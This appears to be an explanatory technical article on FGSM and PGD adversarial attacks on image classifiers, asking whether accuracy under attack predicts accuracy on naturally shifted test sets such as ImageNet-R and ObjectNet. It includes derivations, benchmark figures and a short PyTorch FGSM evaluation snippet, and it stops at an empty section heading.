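# FGSM and PGD attacks as tests of out-of-distribution robustness in image classifiers

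## The attacks, the classifiers and the kinds of distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "garbage truck". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example pictures. A change computed to mislead a network can make it give the wrong class even when the change is too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Two widely used ways of computing one are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as a general-purpose attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

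To test a classifier with either attack, researchers perturb a set of test images, count how many the classifier still gets right, and plot that accuracy against the size of the perturbation or the number of attack steps. Sometimes they also treat the curve as evidence of how the classifier will handle images unlike those it was trained on, such as a chair photographed from above or a street in fog. This idea goes back to the paper that introduced FGSM, in which Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on ordinary images and fails on improbable ones. If the comparison is apt, an attack is a quick way to find out how poorly a classifier handles unusual images. But an attack and a change of camera angle alter an image in very different ways, so only experiments can show whether accuracy under one predicts accuracy under the other.

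### Pixels, scores and gradients

An image classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with three for each pixel: red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. ImageNet, a larger standard dataset, has 1,000 classes in its usual version, and classifiers commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each.

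The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

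The loss is a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently.

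Both attacks hold the classifier's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.4, raising that value by 0.01 increases the loss by about 0.004, and lowering it by 0.01 decreases the loss by about the same amount. Each effect is tiny, but an attack can change thousands of pixel values at once, each in the direction that increases the loss. These figures are approximate because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current image, and its entries change once the image has moved.

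### How large a perturbation is

The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, as measured by a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack shifts one value by 0.03, another by −0.01 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ size is 0.03 and the ℓ2 size is about 0.032.

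The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms nearly agree when an attack alters only two values, but not when it alters thousands. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel value move by the full ε, whereas an ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, which the attack can spread thinly or concentrate in one place. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on ImageNet models with ℓ∞ sizes of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and ℓ2 sizes of 0.1 and 0.5 in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the largest comparison of attacks with natural test sets discussed below. Although 0.5 is the largest of these sizes numerically, on pixel values between 0 and 1 an ℓ2 length of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image moves each value by only about 0.0013.

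The fractions over 255 arise because ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software divides these values by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A change of 8 steps in the stored value therefore becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. ℓ2 lengths convert by the same factor. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) treat 8/255 as the common choice for CIFAR-10 and say that changes of this size are imperceptible.

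An ε given without its scale is nearly useless, because many classifiers rescale their inputs again. The best-known picture in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues uses an ε of 0.007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the conversion applied by their network, GoogLeNet. On the 0–1 scale, the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used an ε of 0.1 on images that preprocessing had given a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Comparing that value with 8/255 requires undoing the preprocessing first.

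### The two attacks

FGSM and PGD, in their usual form, require white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. White-box access is the strictly stronger assumption, as Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. It may be unrealistic for a real intruder, but researchers testing a classifier on their own machine already have it.

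FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

PGD takes many smaller steps, usually starting from a random point near the original image, and recomputes the gradient before each one. After every step it brings the image back into the allowed region, which contains all images within ε of the original.

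PGD's iteration count is the number of steps it takes from one starting point. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test images, and accuracy under attack is accuracy on the perturbed ones. A classifier has a single clean accuracy on a given test set, but its accuracy under attack depends on the attack, the perturbation size and the iteration count.

### In and out of distribution

Machine learning normally tests a classifier on images from the same source as its training images. The mathematical stand-in for "source" is a probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Test data is in-distribution when it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution when it does not. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) writes the second case as an inequality between the training and test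 distributions:

$$P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$$

This definition is broad enough to cover new classes, old classes in new proportions, and the same objects under different lighting. It is also hard to apply literally, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. In practice, researchers go by how the images were produced. For instance, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the original test set as in-distribution and any variant with the same classes but differently distributed images as out-of-distribution.

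Taori and colleagues distinguish natural from synthetic distribution shifts, and this distinction matters most for judging the attacks. In a natural shift, the images are unmodified and differ from the training data because of how people collected them. In a synthetic shift, existing images are altered to test robustness. Photographs taken in fog are therefore a natural shift, while adding fog to a photograph with software creates a synthetic one. FGSM and PGD images are also synthetic.

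The studies repeatedly use six test sets, all with classes from ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so researchers can run an existing classifier on them without retraining it.

- ImageNetV2 is 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet is 50,000 crowdsourced photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) present in *ObjectNet*.
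- ImageNet-A is 7,500 unmodified images in 200 classes, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), who kept only images that a common network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
- ImageNet-R is 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020).
- ImageNet-C is the ImageNet validation images after 15 types of computed corruption (noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts) at five severities each; Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.
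- CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 edition of the same corruptions.

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are synthetic and the other four are natural, but the natural shifts differ widely. ImageNetV2 is about as mild as a shift can be. Recht and colleagues collected its images from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, chose photographs uploaded in a similar period and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, but classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. ImageNet-R consists of non-photographic images, which ImageNet's annotators had been told to exclude.

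ImageNet-A is hard to categorize because its pictures are unmodified but were selected using the errors of a classifier, ResNet-50. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. As in an attack, they searched for failures, but they searched among real photographs. The pictures remain recognizable to people, whose accuracy the researchers estimate at roughly 90%.

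Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) counts 18,574 images in them. The same paper argues that ObjectNet shows objects within scenes, while ImageNet classifiers learned from pictures of single objects, so part of any loss in accuracy could come from clutter. Taori and colleagues acknowledge possible problems with the labels, but note that accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for them. For ObjectNet and the sets with 200 classes, a fair baseline is accuracy on ImageNet images from the same classes, because choosing among 113 or 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

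### Three meanings of out-of-distribution robustness

In this literature, "out-of-distribution robustness" and similar phrases refer to three different measurements. The one at issue when people generalise from FGSM and PGD curves is accuracy on shifted images that have not been attacked, such as those in ImageNet-R or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term this way in their ImageNet-R work. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, calls it "natural robustness" and measures it separately from adversarial robustness.

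Li and colleagues instead attack images that are already shifted, to find out whether a defence that works on the usual test set still works elsewhere. Their results for two CIFAR-10 models show how much the quantities can differ. One model had the highest accuracy under attack in their ranking because of adversarial training, in which a model trains on perturbations generated against it as it learns. The other was designed to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur.

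| Training aimed at | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack, usual test images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% | 44.49% |
| Corruptions | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% | 0.50% |

An FGSM or PGD curve on ordinary test images belongs in the fourth column, and the hope is that it will help predict the third. Here the model with the better third column scores close to zero in the fourth. Two models can't establish a general rule, and this comparison is somewhat biased because half the weight in the shifted score falls on CIFAR-10-C corruptions, which the second model was trained to handle. The benchmark's headline "OOD" figure also averages in what Li and colleagues call threat shift, where the images are the usual ones and only the attack is new to the model.

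The remaining meaning concerns detection. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input, in the simplest case the largest softmax probability, and rejects the input instead of classifying it if the score falls below a threshold. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of this work concerns semantic shift, meaning inputs whose true class is not on the classifier's list. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so a detector should reject a photograph of a model T. rex. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, from 2,000 such images. They measure how well a detector separates these images from ordinary ones, since classification accuracy is meaningless when no label is correct.

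PGD is also used in research on OOD detection, where the confusion gets worse. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), separates "robust OOD detection", where the detector must keep working on manipulated inputs, from "unified robustness", where a single method must withstand both attacks and out-of-distribution inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues studied robust OOD detection. They attacked the detectors themselves with PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing. Some of those defences had looked sound because their developers had attacked only the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues place their study under unified robustness and test whether 16 detectors notice images perturbed to fool the underlying classifier. Both papers report "robustness", "OOD" and PGD together, but neither experiment measures a classifier's accuracy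 on shifted images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences by accuracy under attack, analyses performance under distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection as two separate questions about the same models.

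## How an adversarial shift differs from a natural one

Running FGSM or PGD on a test set produces a second test set with the same labels and slightly different images. If an image X and its label Y are drawn from the original distribution, and Q_θ is an attack on a network with weights θ, then the pairs (Q_θ(X), Y) follow a new distribution, which Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, call the induced distribution. Researchers disagree about whether a single adversarial image lies outside the range of natural images or inside it, in a region of very low probability. Either way, the distribution has changed, so an attacked test set is out-of-distribution in the formal sense, just as a set of photographs taken in fog would be. *TIP* (2017), a paper on interpretability, lists attacks, domain shift and random noise as processes that each induce an alternative test distribution.

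The important difference is that an adversarial shift depends on the classifier's parameters, θ. Photographs taken in fog exist before anyone chooses a classifier, but a white-box attack needs one to produce an image. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and two classifiers label it "cat" when a score is high enough. Classifier A's score is the sum of the two values, and classifier B's is the first value minus the second. To push a cat picture towards the wrong label, FGSM lowers both values by ε when attacking A, but lowers the first and raises the second by ε when attacking B. Each score falls by 2ε. (*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) shows that, for any linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.) But if B receives the picture that FGSM made for A, its score does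 not change, because lowering both values by ε leaves their difference the same.

Tian and Mao's experiments on real networks show how much an adversarial shift depends on the attacked network's weights. They saved checkpoints of a CIFAR-10 network during its adversarial training and ran 10-step PGD with an ε of 8/255 against each one, perturbing the entire training and test sets. They then trained a fresh network in the ordinary way on each perturbed training set and measured its error on the matching test set. The average error was 3.6% for images made against the 80th checkpoint and 23.89% for images made against the 120th. Only the attacked network's weights differed between the two cases. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the error rose from 19% to 48.99%.

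An attack computes its perturbations for a particular classifier, so two classifiers' accuracies under attack are measured on different images, whereas on ObjectNet every classifier receives the same photographs. Testing both classifiers on the same perturbed images wouldn't be fairer, because the attack would have computed those perturbations for only one of them. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this as a covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not in their correct labels, that the attacker renews for each new classifier. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to train on samples from the new distribution, but retraining changes the network's weights, and the attacker can then compute new perturbations for the retrained network.

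The result of an attack also depends on the images it starts from. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image without removing any of its content, changes the accuracy of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models under attack. Retraining on the altered images does not necessarily restore the original accuracy.

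### What the worst case within a radius guarantees

An exact equality connects attacks on single images with shifts of whole distributions. Write P for the original distribution and ℓ(x, y) for the classifier's loss on image x with label y. Then, under mild technical conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big]\;=\;\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le \varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x',y)\big]$$

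On the left, an attacker finds the highest loss within ε of each image, and 𝔼 averages the results. On the right, the attacker chooses a new distribution Q, and the average is the ordinary loss on images from Q. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, W∞, limits the choice of Q. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally defines one distribution as within ε of another if moving each point by at most ε turns the second into the first. This distance depends on the largest movement, whereas more familiar Wasserstein distances use some average of the movements. Labels stay fixed. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) apply the limit separately within each class and keep the class proportions unchanged, so cat pictures can only become other pictures labelled "cat".

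The proof, in outline, bounds each side by the other. An attacker who moves every image to its worst point within ε creates a distribution within ε of P, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, in any distribution Q within ε of P, each image has a partner in P no more than ε away, and its loss can't exceed the highest loss in the region around that partner. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the right side is no larger than the left. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that optimize performance under the worst distribution in a set, states the result as a proposition and notes its close connection with adversarial training. With arbitrary continuous inputs, the left side may not be well defined, so Pydi and Jog worked out conditions under which the various definitions agree. This problem doesn't arise on a computer, where a pixel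 can take only finitely many values.

If a classifier's true worst-case accuracy at a radius of 8/255 is 60%, it gets at least 60% on any version of the test set in which no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255. This holds whether the change comes from a slight tint, weak sensor noise or an attack nobody has invented yet. However, PGD searches for the highest loss and may miss it, so measured accuracy under attack can be higher than the true worst case. The starting photographs are also still ordinary ones. As *A Research Agenda* (2019) notes, this makes the metric a worst case over perturbations but only an average over images.

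The equality guarantees nothing about images farther than ε from every test image. Making the classifier's answers on those images all correct or all wrong would leave both sides of the equality unchanged. The way networks learn might still link a classifier's behavior inside the radius to its behavior outside, but that link wouldn't follow from the equality.

Many harmless changes to an image exceed the size limits set for FGSM and PGD attacks. For instance, brightening an image by 0.1 on the 0–1 scale moves every pixel value that does not clip at 1 by 25.5/255, which is about 6.4 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and 3.2 times the other usual limit, 8/255. If no values clip, the change to a 224 by 224 image has an ℓ2 length of 38.8, while the larger ℓ2 limit that Taori and colleagues used was 0.5.

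Pairing the brightened images with different originals doesn't make the guarantee apply, even though a brightened picture of a dim room could resemble another photograph in the original collection. If no pixel value moves by more than 8/255, or about 0.031, the mean pixel value of the whole collection can't move by more than that either. Brightening moves the mean by 0.1, minus whatever the clipping removes.

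Theorists have tried to stretch the guarantee. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound that tolerates some movement beyond the radius:

$$\text{error under shift}\;\le\;\text{worst-case error within } R\;+\;\frac{\mu}{R}$$

R is the radius, and μ is an ordinary Wasserstein distance, the average distance that images have to move. At most a fraction μ/R of the images can move farther than R. With R at 8/255 and an average move of 0.003, μ/R adds just under 10 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. With an average move of 0.1, as in the brightness example, μ/R is 3.2, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

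Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* that if the loss hardly changes within 2r of the training images, the loss on new images from any distribution within r of the true one stays close to the training loss, apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows. They add that their bounds become vacuous for distant shifts, such as the shift to ImageNet-R, where most pixels differ from those of a photograph.

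The sampling term is a problem even for near shifts. It contains the quantity (2d)^(2D/r² + 1), where d is the number of pixel values and D is the largest total difference between two images, and the number of training images has to outweigh it. For CIFAR-10 with r at 4/255, this quantity would have about three million digits even if no two images differed by more than 100 in total, or about 0.03 per pixel value, which is far less than the difference between real pairs. So the theorem supports the idea that robustness to small perturbations helps with nearby shifts, but yields no usable accuracy figure for images of this kind.

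Distance in pixel values is also a poor guide to difficulty, because changes much smaller than a shift in brightness cause far more errors when an attack picks their direction. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a change in brightness as its example of a shift that should cause no misclassifications, and for a standard model it causes few. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that such a model had an accuracy of about 95% on clean images and 94.0% on the brightness images of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

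### Errors in random noise and errors close by

Ford and colleagues tried to explain why such small changes are enough to cause errors. They compared attacks with Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Noise at σ = 0.1 typically changes an image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding 0.1 to every pixel value. They argue that a classifier that makes even occasional errors on images with this noise should be expected to make errors on images very close to the clean one, and that these errors can be explained without assuming anything strange about neural networks.

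They start from the error set, the collection of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy in noise depends on how often a random noisy copy lands in this set. Robustness to attack depends on how far away its nearest point is. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, so the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Let the plane be at distance d from the clean image. Of all the directions in which noise can push the image, only the one perpendicular to the plane affects the answer, and the noise in that single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this component exceeds d. If μ now stands for the error rate in noise, and Φ for the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so

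$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The number of pixel values, n, does not appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise. Independent noise of typical size σ in each value has a total length of about σ√n, which is about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image with 150,528 values. So a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy images at a distance of about 39 has an error about 0.23 away, some 170 times closer. On CIFAR-10 the noise has length 5.54 and the ratio is about 24.

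The gap is wide because noise spreads its length over every direction, while an attack puts all of its length into the direction of the nearest error. A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over the ImageNet-sized picture, changes each pixel value by 0.0006, or about 0.15 of the smallest step the image file can store. Improving accuracy in noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At the same σ, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases that distance from 0.23 to 0.48.

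Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula holds for them. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They tested standard models and models trained with Gaussian noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10. Most points lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained model's points were furthest from the line, with errors farther away than the line predicts. PGD can only overestimate these distances, because it may miss a nearer error.

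The formula fits individual images less closely. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But PGD with no target class found an error at 0.024, which the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. The half-space estimate was roughly right for the poodle boundary but about ten times too large for the nearest error of any kind.

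The paper also uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ and below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this limit when the error set is a half-space, and no other shape puts the errors farther away. The researchers tested five models by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running 200 steps of PGD from each copy. All five were already close to the limit. Training can therefore do little to move errors farther from noisy images without reducing the error rate in noise.

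However, the theorem concerns distances from noisy images, and people normally attack clean ones. For a clean image, the conclusion depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which isn't guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently because it learned to threshold each pixel to black or white. Yet it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a standard model, and 27.5% in noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, compared with 81.4%. The researchers also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. Many resembled a half-space, but some did not.

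The argument also doesn't extend far beyond noise. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions but cut accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Slight changes that no one designed to mislead a network can also lower accuracy sharply. An ImageNet model trained with noise got 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which differ by JPEG compression artefacts that are hard to see. The half-space formula predicts neither result. The paper gives good evidence for a link between attacks and one synthetic shift, Gaussian noise, but a link to fog, new viewpoints or drawings would need separate evidence.

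The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise still has a practical use. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to work only because they made gradients useless to the attacker, and found that none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) propose also measuring error on noisy images when evaluating a defence, since this takes little computation.

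### Attacks as stand-in shifts

An attack can turn any labelled test set into a shifted one of adjustable strength, so some researchers use FGSM and PGD as convenient examples of distribution shift in general. In *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets* (2019), Abbasi, Shui and colleagues trained networks with an extra class for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, then tested them on FGSM images made without access to the tested network's gradients. The best of these networks rejected such images when the perturbations were relatively large, as the images moved away from the training data in the network's internal representation. Whether FGSM images behaved like unfamiliar inputs therefore depended on the perturbation size, ε.

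In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) describe a detector that watches a stream of images and raises an alarm when a batch, or window, no longer resembles the original data. It learns from unshifted images what share should pass each of several confidence thresholds, then checks whether too few images in the window do. To test it, they shifted ImageNet images with FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise, rotation and zooming out, and added ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The main results pool these shifts, as though they were all examples of the same problem.

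The attacks made tiny changes to the images. FGSM used ε values from 0.00007 to 0.0005, and PGD used 0.0001 with 10 steps. Even if these values refer to the 0–1 pixel scale, the largest is about an eighth of one step in a stored image file, and one sixty-third of 8/255. The attacks still reduced accuracy a lot. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of the three networks in the study lost at the strongest setting of each synthetic shift.

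| Shift | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.0005 | 21.15 | 20.79 | 16.56 |
| PGD, ε = 0.0001 | 5.74 | 4.61 | 4.11 |
| Rotation by 25° | 10.30 | 14.29 | 14.49 |
| Zooming out to 50% | 14.83 | 28.28 | 29.42 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 34.28 | 51.42 | 74.90 |

ViT-T lost the least accuracy under both attacks and the most under everything else, although it lost only slightly more than MobileNetV3-S on rotation and zoom. ResNet50 shows the reverse pattern. Someone who used the FGSM row to choose a network for rotated or noisy images would have picked the worst of the three. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule. The noise result also doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues, because their formula concerns the distance to the nearest error for a given image, not the ranking of different architectures at one fixed ε.

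The best choice of detector also depends on the shift. Bar-Shalom and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a shifted window of images as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. With ResNet50 and windows of only 10 images, their method scored 71% on FGSM images at an ε of 0.0001, while a method that compares the network's internal representations of the two sets of images scored 61%. On ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar classes, the second method scored 96% and theirs scored 61%. Both scored 100% on ImageNet-A.

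## Making test images with one gradient step

In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests, FGSM lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by 21 percentage points with an ε of only 0.0005. Such a small change can have this large an effect because the attack chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel value separately, using a rule derived in a short calculation.

### Deriving the formula

Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with label y, g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, and η for the perturbation. Close to x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel value's change times its gradient entry:

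$$J(x+\eta,\,y)\;\approx\;J(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

Goodfellow and colleagues treated this approximation as exact and looked for the perturbation that makes the sum largest when no pixel value may move by more than ε. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value on its own, so the best move for one doesn't depend on the others. It is +ε where the gradient entry is positive and −ε where it is negative:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

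Under the linear approximation, the step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A pixel value with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

Under an ℓ2 limit it isn't free, since moving one value further leaves less length for the rest. The best perturbation then points along the gradient itself:

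$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) print the FGSM formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* without the sign function or the division by the gradient's length. Used as printed, the formula would give a perturbation whose size depends on that length. The gradient is close to zero for images the network classifies very confidently, so the attack would barely change them.

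For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. The score is w·x + b, with weights w and constant b, and the label y is +1 or −1. The loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), rises as the score moves toward the wrong side. Its gradient is a positive number times −yw, so its signs are the same at every point and the first step is the best one. This does not hold with three or more classes, even if every score is linear, because the gradient mixes the weights of all the classes according to their current probabilities, which change as the image changes.

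A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a two-class linear classifier has weights that all have magnitude 0.01, for example, FGSM at ε = 8/255 changes its score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the classifier had given the correct class a probability of 0.70, that probability falls to 0.47 and the classifier picks the wrong class. When every value instead changes by 8/255 with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel. The resulting shift in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and the probability stays at about 0.70. The FGSM change is about 55 times this standard deviation, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072.

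### Running the attack

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has an official tutorial that attacks an MNIST classifier with FGSM. The core of the attack takes a few lines:

```python
model.eval()
x = images.clone().requires_grad_(True)       # pixel values from 0 to 1
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(normalize(x)), labels)
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
x_adv = (x + eps * grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
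x_adv = (x_adv * 255).round() / 255
correct = model(normalize(x_adv)).argmax(1) == labels
```

The first line puts the network in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales values using the other images in the batch. An attack computed in training mode therefore follows the gradient of a slightly different network from the one being tested, which usually weakens the attack and makes the measured accuracy too high. Batch normalisation also updates its stored averages on every pass in training mode, so perturbed images can alter the network for all later measurements. Since version 2.3.0, the attack library Foolbox has warned users every time a PyTorch model is in training mode, according to release notes listed by PyUp.

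Normalisation causes the most misleading errors. Many ImageNet networks take inputs that have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation, usually 0.485 and 0.229 for red values. The code above normalises inside the function that the attack differentiates, so ε stays on the 0–1 scale. Foolbox does the same by wrapping the normalisation and the network into one model with pixel bounds of 0 and 1. If someone instead normalises first and then adds 8/255, the red value in the original image changes by only 8/255 × 0.229, or about 1.8/255. The attack is then less than a quarter of its stated size, and the network looks more robust than it is.

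Clipping a normalised image to the range 0 to 1 turns every red value below 0.485 into 0.485 and every one above 0.714 into 0.714, which removes most of the picture's contrast. Accuracy then drops even at ε = 0, so you can detect the mistake by running the code once with ε = 0 and comparing the result with clean accuracy.

The loss also needs a label. FGSM normally uses the true label, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend using the network's own prediction, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a linear classifier labels such perturbations, without the images, much more accurately than the best linear classifier labels the original dataset. The true and predicted labels are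 the same for images the network classifies correctly. For misclassified images, a step away from the predicted label sometimes leads to the correct one, which raises accuracy slightly. Foolbox avoids this problem by returning misclassified images unchanged.

The `clamp` in the code clips pixel values to the valid range, so a white pixel can't exceed the maximum value. Without it, the attack produces inputs that no image file could contain, and the measured accuracy may be too low. Clipping matters more for MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or fully white, than for photographs. The cleverhans library makes clipping optional, so two people can run its FGSM at the same ε and get different results.

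The rounding line matters only for small or fractional ε. Rounding leaves a change of 8/255 intact, but a change of 0.5/255, one of the sizes in Taori and colleagues' PGD tests, either vanishes or doubles to 1/255. Papernot and colleagues note that some successful perturbations are too small to store in an 8-bit image. Skipping the rounding is harmless when testing the network as a mathematical function, but it can understate accuracy on saved and reloaded images. Resized photographs have pixel values between the levels that a file can store, so a fair comparison requires rounding the clean images too.

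### Early results and a flat curve

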